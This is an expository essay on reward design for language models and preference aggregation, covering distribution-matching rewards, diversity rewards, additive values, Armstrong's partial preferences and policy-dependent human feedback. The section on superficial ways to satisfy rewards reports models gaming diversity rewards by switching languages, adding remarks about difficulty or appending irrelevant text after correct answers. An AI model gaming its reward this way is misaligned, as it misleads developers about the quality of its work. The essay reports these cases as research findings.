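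Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy is tractable to optimise in general. They offer no proof, and leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work. Lower in the hierarchy, reward machines, regularised reinforcement learning (which includes entropy bonuses) and three other formalisms can each express a ranking that the other four can't.

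Some useful objectives may avoid the difficulty of the general case. Convex reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with general utilities, uses objectives that are convex functions of the occupancy measure. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so minimizing it step by step doesn't leave the policy stuck in a dip above the lowest point. The squared distance from 50/50 is convex, but the quota's threshold isn't.

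### Recomputing the reward as the policy changes

Any smooth objective is nearly linear close to the current policy, so a set of scores can approximate it there. Developers could therefore score each response by the derivative of the objective with respect to that response's probability. They would train briefly on these scores, recompute them at the new policy, and repeat.

For the coin, let the objective be minus the squared distance from the target, $-(p_H-\tfrac12)^2-(p_T-\tfrac12)^2$. The score for each outcome $x$ is then $2(\tfrac12-p_x)$. When the policy answers heads 80% of the time, heads scores −0.6 and tails scores +0.6. Suppose each round of training lowers the probability of heads by a tenth of the gap between the scores. That probability goes from 0.80 to 0.68, then to 0.61 and 0.56, and approaches 0.5. If it ever falls below 0.5, heads scores higher than tails and the probability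 rises again.

This is consistent with the earlier result about pairs of scores. At 50/50 both scores are zero, so they rank every policy equally. The policy stays at 50/50 because the scores change as soon as it moves away. If the developers froze the initial scores, training would end with a policy that always answers tails. If they trained the policy to the optimum before each update to the scores, it would alternate between always tails and always heads.

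Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, apply this repair to language models. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's mean more likely. Their reward for a response with outcome $x$ is

$$2\,\bigl(q(x)-\hat p_{-i}(x)\bigr),$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability and $\hat p_{-i}(x)$ is the share of the other responses in the group with the same outcome. If 48 of 64 flips of a supposedly fair coin come up heads, each head earns −0.49 and each tail +0.52. The calculation leaves out the response it is scoring, because counting it would push the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the expected update is exactly a step down the squared distance to the target. The subtraction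 adds a bias that shrinks as the group grows.

A score for a set of outputs needs some rule for dividing the credit among its members. Under GRPO, giving the whole group one score for how well it matches the target provides no training signal, because every response's score then equals the group's mean and the difference is always zero. Arabi and colleagues tried splitting 256 responses into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores, but on most of the training distributions, the median error was the same at the end of training as at the start.

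The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that could usually name a distribution correctly but couldn't sample from it. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Training reduced this to 4%, still eight times the target. The table gives the results on five families of distributions that the model never saw in training. The error is the distance to the target from the table of values above, minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance.

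| Method | Median error | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best change to decoding | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Recomputed reward | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Supervised training fitted the training distributions more closely, but it damaged the model's other abilities. The recomputed reward removed 79% of the error on most of the training distributions but only 36% on the new families, so much of what the model learned was specific to the distributions it was trained on. The reward worked better when the prompt stated how people in a given country had answered an opinion question and asked for one answer drawn from that distribution. On this task and a similar one with coloured balls in an urn, training removed between 80% and 92%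 of the error on test prompts and lowered the knowledge test score by 2.1 points.

The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. Arabi and colleagues also tried a reward that recorded only whether an outcome was too common or too rare. It worked about as well as their original reward on most distributions but failed on those with many rare outcomes. An outcome with a target probability of 0.1% kept a positive expected reward until the model produced it about 1.1% of the time.

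### Rewarding variety

Unlike in the coin experiments, nobody can write down the target distribution for jokes or travel tips, so researchers who want varied answers usually reward differences between the answers.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are different from each other, the first two each get 2/3 and the others each get 1. The reward is the response's diversity multiplied by a quality score.

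They compared this with training on quality alone, using 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 distinct answers on a test of novelty. Training on quality alone cut this to 2.08, while the product reward raised it slightly to 5.49. The product reward also improved quality more. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the model's win rate rose from 31.9% before training to 48.7% with quality alone and 55.2% with the product reward. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety made the model explore more during training. When asked for one place to look for a leather wallet, the 70-billion-parameter version answered Amazon all four times before this training. After training with the product reward, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

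Suppose a model is trained with the product reward on a prompt that has two kinds of good answer, with quality 0.9 and 0.6, and let $p$ be the share of the first kind. In a large group, an answer of the first kind receives a reward of $0.9(1-p)$ and an answer of the second kind receives $0.6p$. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the base model, training settles where these are equal, at $p=0.6$. With equal qualities it settles at 50/50, so this reward would fix the fair-coin case without anyone stating a target. It couldn't produce a 70/30 coin unless heads were given a higher quality score than tails, despite not being a better answer.

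Chen and colleagues score the variety of the whole group of responses. They turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning and compute the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the vectors. For two responses with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 1 when they are unrelated and 0.19 when $s$ is 0.9. If any two responses in a larger group are identical, the determinant is zero, however different the rest are. Chen and colleagues modify the matrix slightly to keep training stable, then credit each response with how much including it changes the logarithm of the determinant.

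A small experiment in which the model recommends a city to visit shows why the reward uses a determinant. When trained on quality alone, the model kept recommending the same city. Adding a reward for the average distance between pairs of responses produced recommendations dominated by two major cities, because two tight clusters far apart have a high average distance. The determinant penalises repetition inside each cluster, and it gave the widest range of cities. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the determinant reward barely changed accuracy on a single attempt (76.3%, against 76.8% for ordinary training) but raised the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right from 87.9% to 91.2%.

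Models have also found superficial ways to satisfy such rewards. Li and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. On competition maths, a model trained this way often raised the count by switching languages or adding remarks about how difficult the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on quality alone and 26.9% with the classifier. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when their quality reward checked only the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look different from one another. They then scored quality with a reward model, because checking the final answer doesn't penalise text that follows it.

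Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, guard against such tricks by giving the diversity reward only to stories that reach a minimum quality. A language model labels each story with one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones, and the reward is highest when the labels in a group are spread evenly. In a group of nine stories, for example, each genre should appear once. If four are mysteries, each mystery gets 0.625 for genre instead of 1. A separate term rewards the use of different names, with a cap so that the model writing the stories gains nothing by filling them with characters. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report that their approach improves measures of diversity by more than 9% on average over other approaches.

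An even spread across the nine genres is easy to define, but it is a substantive choice, because readers don't want equal numbers of each. Someone who asks for a ghost story doesn't want a romance, but the quality score checks whether a story follows its prompt. When the prompt leaves the genre open, the designer's list of categories determines which differences count as variety.

### Sets within one response, and choices across several

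Another approach is to put the whole set of answers inside one response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, ask a model for several different answers at once and reward it for each correct one. An ordinary score for a single response is then enough, because all the answers to be compared are in that response.

On a medical dataset where several diagnoses may fit the symptoms, three diagnoses in one response from a model trained to give several answers scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. The single response also used about 40% fewer tokens. However, its first diagnosis was right in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. On programming problems, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%.

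This works well for a doctor who wants a list of possibilities, but it doesn't help with the surgeon stories, because each reader wants one story. A model could list a hundred coin flips, half heads and half tails, and still answer heads to everyone who asks for a single flip.

Consistency has to be scored across conversations, because the relevant choices occur in separate ones and can't be moved into one. Language models that compare two answers often favour whichever comes first. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents each pair of answers in both orders and compares the model's two responses. Each response earns +1 for a correct choice or −1 for a wrong one, and a weight $\lambda$ is added if the two responses choose the same answer or subtracted if they don't. For multiple-choice questions with four options,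 the method uses five of the 24 possible orders and rewards agreement with the most common choice. In tests on seven benchmarks, it reduced the effect of order and labels more than existing methods did, while overall performance stayed high.

The weight $\lambda$ has to be small enough that the model isn't rewarded more for agreement than for being right. If the model chooses correctly in one order and wrongly in the other, the total reward for the two responses is $-2\lambda$, ignoring small terms for length and format. If it chooses wrongly both times, the total is $-2+2\lambda$, which is higher when $\lambda$ exceeds ½.

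### Acts that do no noticeable harm on their own

The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a related problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current running through a thousand victims. The presses together cause severe pain, but no victim can feel the difference one press makes, so each torturer could claim to have made nobody noticeably worse off. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

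Whether a score for each press could capture this depends on how the harm builds up. If every press adds the same tiny amount of pain, the total is a sum, and a small negative score for each press is right. The mistake would then be the rater's, for rounding harms too small to feel down to zero. But if the first hundred presses do nothing and the next hundred hurt, the harm of a press depends on how many others there are, so no fixed score is right.

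A chatbot's policy sets its answers to all users at once, like a single decision about all thousand buttons. Suppose many people ask it to recommend a beach. A quiet beach is worth $10-8p$ to each visitor, where $p$ is the share of users who go there, and a large public beach is always worth 6. A rater who considers one user at a time prefers the quiet beach, by 10 to 6. If the chatbot then sends everyone there, the quiet beach is worth only 2 to each of them.

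Updating the scores as the crowd grows isn't enough. If each recommendation is scored by what the beach is currently worth to the visitor, training settles at $p=\tfrac12$, where both beaches are worth 6. The users are then no better off than if nobody had heard of the quiet one. The score must also subtract the value that each new visitor takes away from the people already there. The score for the quiet beach is then $10-16p$, which equals 6 at $p=\tfrac14$. At that point users get 6.5 on average, the highest possible value. A reward that changes with the policy can therefore still lead to the wrong mixture if it measures how good an output is now instead of how much one more such output would change the total.

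AI companies have had to consider responses as policies mainly because of misuse, since a chatbot usually can't tell who is asking. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which response policy would be best overall. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It also notes that because copies of a model share the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

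The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, handled a similar case by assigning responsibility. In its example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should answer, even though a thief could use the same information, because anyone who misuses it is responsible for the misuse.

A reward model that scores one answer at a time can sometimes account for all the senders of a message. Suppose 999 of 1,000 senders each gain 1 from an answer and the other uses it to cause a loss of 5,000. The average effect is about −4, so refusing is better. If the loss were 500, the average would be about +0.5, and answering would be better. Because the total effect is the sum of the individual gains and losses, the reward model can use the average as the answer's score. The rater needs to know who sends such messages, but not what the policy does in other conversations.

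Averaging over users doesn't work for the surgeon stories or the beach. Male and female heroes get the same average score across everyone who asks for a story, and the average score for recommending a beach depends on where the chatbot sends other users. In both cases the best policy is a mixture of responses. A developer can describe that mixture in a written guideline, but a fixed score for each response can't make it the only optimum.

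## When a part can be valued apart from the whole

Judges often score the parts of a response or a machine separately, even when they could judge the whole. Whether those scores can add up to the value of the whole depends on how the other parts affect a judge's preferences for any one part.

In the earlier example, a machine's bolts and nuts need the same thread. Change A replaces its inch bolts with metric ones, and change B does the same for its nuts. An engineer values the four possible machines as follows.

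| | Inch nuts | Metric nuts (change B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inch bolts** | 6 | 3 |
| **Metric bolts (change A)** | 2 | 10 |

Switching from inch to metric bolts lowers the machine's value by 4 if the nuts are inch and raises it by 7 if they are metric. The difference between these two effects, 11, is the *interaction* between switching the bolts and switching the nuts. The interaction is the same when calculated from the effects of switching the nuts, which lowers the value by 3 with inch bolts and raises it by 8 with metric bolts.

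No pair of separate scores reproduces this table, because A would have to be worth both −4 and +7. As with the attic and the bedroom that shared a pile of boxes, separate scores can't even rank the machines correctly, because both changes would need negative scores and the best machine would then come last.

A developer could still fit a starting value and one score per change to the four machines by least squares. Each score is the average of that change's two effects, +1.5 for A and +2.5 for B. The predicted values are 3.25 for neither change, 4.75 for A alone, 5.75 for B alone and 7.25 for both. This fit ranks the best machine first but the working inch machine last, so a system that could change only the bolts would earn reward for lowering that machine's value from 6 to 2. The scores also depend on the sample. If a share $q$ of the machines with either type of bolt has metric nuts, A's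 average effect is $11q-4$, which is positive only when $q$ is above 4/11.

### What additive scores ask of a person's preferences

People who say they prefer cheap flats mean that they prefer the cheaper of two flats with the same size and location, not that they prefer any cheaper flat to any more expensive one. *Separability*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, bases its definitions on such comparisons. A person's preferences are *weakly separable* if, for each attribute, their ranking of the options stays the same whatever the other attributes are. The engineer's preferences are not weakly separable, because the ranking of bolts depends on the nuts. Neither are the preferences of someone who wants four friends to be equally happy. If three of the friends are at happiness level 2, this person prefers level 2 to level 8 for the fourth, but if the three are at level 8, they prefer level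 8.

Weak separability is not enough for additive scores. *Separability* gives the example of someone who, at £500 a month, prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m², but at £400 prefers the beach flat. This person may still always prefer a lower price, a larger flat and a given location when nothing else differs. But suppose each attribute had its own score. The score for £500 would appear on both sides of the first comparison and cancel, which leaves

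$$V(50\text{ m}^2)+V(\text{central})>V(40\text{ m}^2)+V(\text{beach}).$$

At £400 the price cancels too, and the inequality points the other way. Both can't hold.

*Strong separability* requires the ranking of options on any group of attributes, such as size and location together, to stay the same whatever the remaining attributes are. Economists call each such group *preferentially independent* of the rest. In 1960 Gérard Debreu proved, in essence, that a complete and transitive ranking over three or more attributes can be represented by adding up a separate score for each attribute if and only if the ranking is strongly separable. If the range of possibilities is rich enough, those scores are also unique except for the choice of unit and zero.

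With only two attributes, strong separability is equivalent to weak separability, so Debreu's result needs a different condition, called double cancellation. It requires that if $(x_1,y_1)$ is at least as good as $(x_2,y_2)$, and $(x_2,y_3)$ is at least as good as $(x_3,y_1)$, then $(x_1,y_3)$ is at least as good as $(x_3,y_2)$. Any additive scores satisfy this, because the scores for $x_2$ and $y_1$ cancel when the first two comparisons are added. The theorem also assumes attributes that vary continuously, as price does. With on-off features, a ranking can be strongly separable and still have no additive scores, though the smallest counterexample, which Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published in 1959, has five features.

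Additivity greatly reduces the number of values that must be specified. A full table for ten on-off features has 1,024 entries, while an additive model needs only a starting value and ten scores.

Debreu's theorem concerns rankings, but training maximises an average, so the sizes of the scores also matter. Suppose a farmer ranks rectangular fields by area. Adding the logarithms of width and height gives the same ranking, because their sum is the logarithm of the area. The farmer would trade a 4 by 4 field for an even chance of a 1 by 1 or a 6 by 6 field, since the average area rises from 16 to 18.5. But the average logarithm of the area falls from 2.77 to 1.79, so a system trained on the additive scores would refuse a gamble that the farmer wants.

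Additive scores extend to gambles only if a person's preferences meet a stronger condition called additive independence, which Keeney and Raiffa treat in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each option of each part the same probability and differ only in which options occur together. For the engineer, an even chance of both changes or neither has an average value of 8, while an even chance of A alone or B alone has an average value of 2.5. The gap of 5.5 is half the interaction, so the engineer would be indifferent only if the interaction were zero.

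The parts can also follow one another in time. *Separability* considers a person who cares only about the amount of pleasure on each day, $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on. Suppose this person's preferences are strongly separable and also *stationary*, meaning that adding the same day in front of two sequences never changes their order. The value of a sequence then takes the form

$$V=v(p_1)+\delta\,v(p_2)+\delta^2 v(p_3)+\dots$$

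for some fixed $\delta$. This is the discounted return of reinforcement learning. Someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, violates both conditions, because wine tonight is worth less after wine yesterday. *Separability* finds nothing irrational in that, and it is hard to see why anyone would.

### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that values add up. His principle of organic unities concerns intrinsic value, the value something has for its own sake. Zimmerman, in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, formulates it as a ban on assuming that a whole has the same intrinsic value as its parts added together, though it sometimes may. Brown, in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, lists everyday cases in which values don't add up, such as a team of mediocre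 footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individuals. A moral case is pleasure at another person's suffering. Pleasure is usually good, but the suffering seems worse when somebody enjoys it.

Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, accepts that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, but disagrees with Moore about why. Moore thinks each part keeps its intrinsic value in any context and the whole can have some further value, while Dancy thinks the value of the part itself can change with context. His argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and not in another. That you borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to give it back to them, but perhaps not if they stole it from a library. If value gives us reasons, and those reasons change with context, it is natural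 to conclude that the value does too.

Both views can account for the engineer's table. On a Moorean account, A is worth −4 and B −3 wherever they occur, and the combination adds 11, so making both changes gives 6 − 4 − 3 + 11 = 10. On a Dancy-style account, B takes the machine from 6 to 3, and A, which is worth +7 when B is present, takes it to 10. Adding the value each change has in the other's presence would give 6 + 7 + 8 = 21, which counts the interaction twice. A designer could build the first version as a separate score for the combination, or the second as a score for bolts that takes the nuts as input. Either version needs a score that depends on both the bolts and the nuts.

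The dispute matters for moral arguments that test one factor at a time. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the cousin in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds him already drowning and watches. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan called arguments of this kind "contrast arguments" in a 1988 paper on what he named the additive fallacy. He objected that they rely on the assumption that a factor makes the same difference everywhere, when a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still matter in others. Rachels's cases still support the narrower conclusion that the distinction between killing and letting die makes little difference when the motive is greed.

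### Describing the parts more fully

Zimmerman doubts Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and *Separability* suggests a general way to defend additivity. If a person's preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, the list probably leaves out something the person cares about for its own sake. Someone who prefers steady pleasure to wild swings cares about steadiness as well as the pleasure on each day, so steadiness should be listed as a separate attribute.

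Adding a third item, whether the threads match, repairs the engineer's list in the same way. If the machine has a starting value of 0.5 and metric bolts add 1.5, metric nuts 2.5 and matching threads 5.5, the four totals are 6, 2, 3 and 10, as in the table.

This repair would have worked for any four values, because it uses four numbers to fit them. It also makes separability impossible to violate. Testing whether metric bolts are better with everything else fixed now means keeping the same nuts and not changing whether the threads match. But if the nuts stay the same, changing the bolts changes whether the threads match. No two of the four machines differ in only one item on the new list, so the test has no pair to compare.

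Brown argues that additivity is a significant claim only when the parts, like the whole, can exist independently, so it is significant for material objects but not for propositions. A bolt, for example, can exist by itself. But "the threads match" is a proposition about both a bolt and a nut, so adding it to a list of parts puts a fact about the whole among the parts.

That standard may be too strict for a designer. Suppose the bolts and the nuts each come in three thread sizes, which makes nine possible machines. An additive model could use six numbers: a starting value, two scores for the other bolt sizes, two for the other nut sizes and one for matching. Six numbers can't fit every set of nine values, so the engineer learns something if they do fit. The score for matching may also apply to a machine that nobody has built yet. Adding scores for combinations of features keeps additivity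 testable as long as the model uses fewer numbers than there are cases. With ten on-off features, a score for every pair brings the total to 56 numbers, far fewer than the 1,024 possible cases. Adding a score for every larger combination brings the total to 1,024, and the model can then fit any set of values.

The reward model's input has to include the new item, just as it had to include the time of the last painkiller dose. For example, an inspector who sees only bolts can't score whether their threads match those of the nuts.

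### Armstrong's partial preferences

When people compare two options, they rarely have a full list of attributes in mind. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, started from this observation in a 2019 agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function, which gives a number to every possible world. His basic unit is the *partial preference*, a comparison someone makes inside a mental model with only a few variables.

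In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong gives the example of deciding whether to walk or run home. A few foreground variables matter, such as tiredness or being late to meet a friend. Everything else is background, including the GDP of Sweden and the distance from Earth to the Voyager 2 probe. Let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the two options and $Z$ the set of background conditions. The partial preference is the judgement that

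$$(y^+,z)\ \text{is better than}\ (y^-,z)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } Z.$$

This all-else-equal judgement holds only within the normal range that $Z$ covers. For example, Voyager 2's position would affect how fast you ran if it were about to hit you. An engineer who has worked only with inch nuts is right to prefer inch bolts in that setting, but the preference reverses in a workshop with metric nuts, which the engineer's mental model never included.

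Armstrong calls a partial preference simple if it comes from one mental model and one comparison. He proposes to find simple preferences by asking brief hypothetical questions that don't move the person far from their current frame of mind. Some questions involve many comparisons, such as whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all ten die. Armstrong's own answer weighs the relic's history, the people who would miss it, the firefighters' youth and the fact that they accepted such risks. He treats this answer as a composite of many partial preferences, joined by reasoning that itself reflects a view about what to consider.

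The definition took Armstrong several attempts. The first version could compare only two fixed options, so it could not express "the more people smile, the better". In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, he replaced it with a preorder, a ranking that may leave some worlds unranked. That allowed too many kinds of structure, so in *Toy model piece 4 partial preferences re re visited* he settled on a rule that pairs each world with a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one person fewer. He also stopped assuming that foreground and background separate cleanly everywhere. For example, a population of $10^{20}$ makes sense in a civilisation that spans the stars but not in a village, so one can't raise the population that far while keeping the village fixed.

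### Combining them into one utility function

The agenda's method is to group similar partial preferences, extend each to all possible worlds, weight it by its strength and combine the results. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be less biased, adjust the weights. The resulting utility function can depend on the whole history of the world, so it need not be a sum of scores for separate acts.

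Armstrong first planned to give each partial preference its own small utility function and add them up. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* shows why this fails. In a version of his example that uses drinks, someone prefers tea to coffee and to water, and prefers coffee to water, juice and milk, each with strength 1. Each preference adds half a point to the better drink and takes half a point from the worse one. Tea and coffee then tie at 1, although the person prefers tea, because coffee also gains points from being preferred to juice and milk, which nobody compared with tea. One more such preference, for coffee over cocoa, would rank coffee above tea.

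His replacement treats each preference as a claim about the distance between two outcomes. If preference $i$ ranks $H_i$ above $G_i$ with strength $w_i$, and each preference makes one comparison, the best utility function $U$ minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\bigl(w_i-[U(H_i)-U(G_i)]\bigr)^2.$$

With coffee set at 0, tea scores 2/3, water −2/3, and juice and milk −1 each. The gap between tea and water is 4/3, a compromise between the gap of 1 from comparing them directly and the gap of 2 from comparing each with coffee.

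This method can reproduce the engineer's values exactly if the engineer compares whole machines. The engineer prefers neither change to A alone by 4 and to B alone by 3, and prefers both changes to A alone by 8 and to B alone by 7. Those four distances are consistent, and they put both changes 4 above neither. But suppose the engineer answers with only today's inch machine in mind, preferring inch bolts by 4 and inch nuts by 3. If somebody then applies both answers to all machines, the machine with both changes comes out 7 below the present one instead of 4 above it. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about unfamiliar situations, which shrinks the 7 but still ranks the machine with both changes below the present one. Asking the engineer about bolts for a machine with metric nuts would correct the ranking, but somebody has to know to ask.

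Armstrong illustrates the method in *Full toy model for preference learning* with a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. For a red cube, the robot prefers the right bin to the wrong one with strength 20, the right bin to the floor with strength 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with strength 12. The formula gives the right bin a value of 10.46, the floor 0 and the wrong bin −10.46. For blue eggs, each strength is 3 lower and the right bin's value is 8.60. The robot also has a weak preference for treating cubes and eggs alike, which lowers each cube strength by 1 and raises each egg strength by 1. The right bin's value is then about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs. In a variant with two robots, the first wants to achieve at least as much as its partner. Armstrong combines their results with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, so he doesn't assume that everything a person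 values is additive.

Armstrong's least convincing step is to give the same average utility to groups of outcomes that nobody has compared with each other. In the comments on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, one reader imagines two preferences, one about social connection when everyone's basic needs are met and the other about safety nets in extreme poverty. Since no comparison links them, the good worlds and the bad ones get the same average utility. Armstrong answers that the person should supply a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse. But his toy model has the same problem. The robot never compared an egg on the conveyor belt with an egg on the floor, and some positions on the belt get a positive value that Armstrong calls very odd.

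Another reader pointed out that the preorder version depends on how finely one divides the worlds. A chain of four worlds gets the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, so the best world of the longer chain scores higher. Adding two worlds to the bottom of the shorter chain, each differing from its worst world only by the position of one atom, makes that chain run from −4 to 4, and its best world then scores higher than the other chain's. Armstrong replied that such trivial preferences should form a separate group with a very low weight, which works if someone has already judged them trivial.

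Other critics doubt the whole design. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares it to early image recognition, where hand-designed features lost to large models with plenty of computing power. It also warns that people often state principles about their own preferences that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. One reader of the agenda wrote that he values positive conscious experience but has no idea how to extend this value to arbitrary physical systems, since he can't tell which of them have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning cannot yet do this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that describing human values as preferences loses much of their meaning, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale.

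### Recording when a preference holds

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a more modest way to write down all-else-equal preferences. It is a diagram with a small table for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the ranking of the second's values depends on the first, and the table gives the ranking for each case. A diner might prefer fish to meat, white wine with fish and red wine with meat. The arrow then runs from the dish to the wine, and the wine's table has two lines, one for each dish. Ten on-off variables that each depend on at most two others need at most 40 lines. If the arrows form no loops, one can find the best outcome by following them, in this case by choosing the dish first and then the wine.

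Armstrong notes that CP-nets resemble his own partial preferences. The main difference is that his background conditions are mostly implicit, while a CP-net lists the variables that can change a ranking. A designer who had a CP-net would know what information to give a judge of wine. But a comment on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* points out that a CP-net doesn't turn into a utility function.

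The engineer's CP-net illustrates this drawback. The ranking of bolts depends on the nuts and the ranking of nuts depends on the bolts, so the arrows form a loop. Changing either part improves a machine with mismatched threads but makes the inch machine or the metric machine worse. No series of single improvements leads from one matched machine to the other, so the CP-net leaves them unranked, and anyone who starts with the inch machine and makes only single improvements stays at 6. Strengths would rank them, since the metric machine beats the one with only metric bolts by 8 and the inch machine beats it by 4. Without strengths, the engineer has to compare the two matched machines directly.

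## What human ratings of single behaviours leave unsaid

A teacher may write "well done" on a 60% test paper from a pupil who usually fails, and "see me" on a 60% paper from the best pupil in the class. Each comment depends on what the teacher knows about the pupil as well as on the mark. Like the background conditions of Armstrong's partial preferences, that knowledge stays in the teacher's head. Anyone who later used the papers to work out what a mark of 60% is worth would find the comments contradictory.

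People who rate a single behaviour of an AI system also draw on their own ideas of what the system usually does, what will happen next and what it could have done instead. If the reward model's input contains only the behaviour, the influence of those ideas on the ratings becomes part of the behaviour's fitted score.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

Researchers had noticed that people give a learner less feedback as it improves, but the trainers could simply have been getting tired. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran an experiment whose results tiredness can't explain. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and its first two walks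 matched the description. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from punishment, including a mild electric shock, to praise and treats, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The table gives the feedback for the first step of that walk.

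| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the same step from the same square if it improved on the dog's record and punished it if it didn't. A reward that depends only on the square and the step must be the same for all three dogs, whatever their records.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore read feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

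$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its usual policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise while the learner always takes the worst action, but its advantage falls to −5 once the learner always takes the best one. The best action's advantage shrinks from 10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising it.

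The dog experiment only roughly fits this account. An action that a learner always takes has an advantage of zero, but participants punished the alright dogs for their usual detour. Participants punished these dogs at least as harshly as the good dogs, whose behaviour had got worse, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

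Many reinforcement learning algorithms include a critic, which estimates whether an action turned out better than expected, and they make the action more or less likely accordingly. COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback, whereas an algorithm that treated feedback as reward would search for the behaviour that collects the most praise in total. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage under the current policy.

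An earlier method, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed score for the action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can fail. They taught a robot to stay still near a ball by rewarding it many times in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects in front of it, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered the score for staying still until it was less than the score for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

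COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback does express an advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for feedback that expresses an advantage, a reward or a policy.

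If a developer collects ratings once and fits a fixed reward model to them, the model doesn't capture how each behaviour compared with what the learner usually did. For example, if a trainer praised a badly behaved dog for taking a detour, a model fitted to that praise would keep rewarding the detour after the dog had learned the shorter route.

### When a stepping stone scores like a goal

People also rate behaviour by where it seems to be heading. The usual method of learning from comparisons assumes that a rater comparing two stretches of behaviour considers only the total reward earned in each. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a grid on which only one square earns a reward. Under the usual assumption, a rater would be indifferent between a path towards that square and a path away from it if neither reached it, but real people would choose the path towards it.

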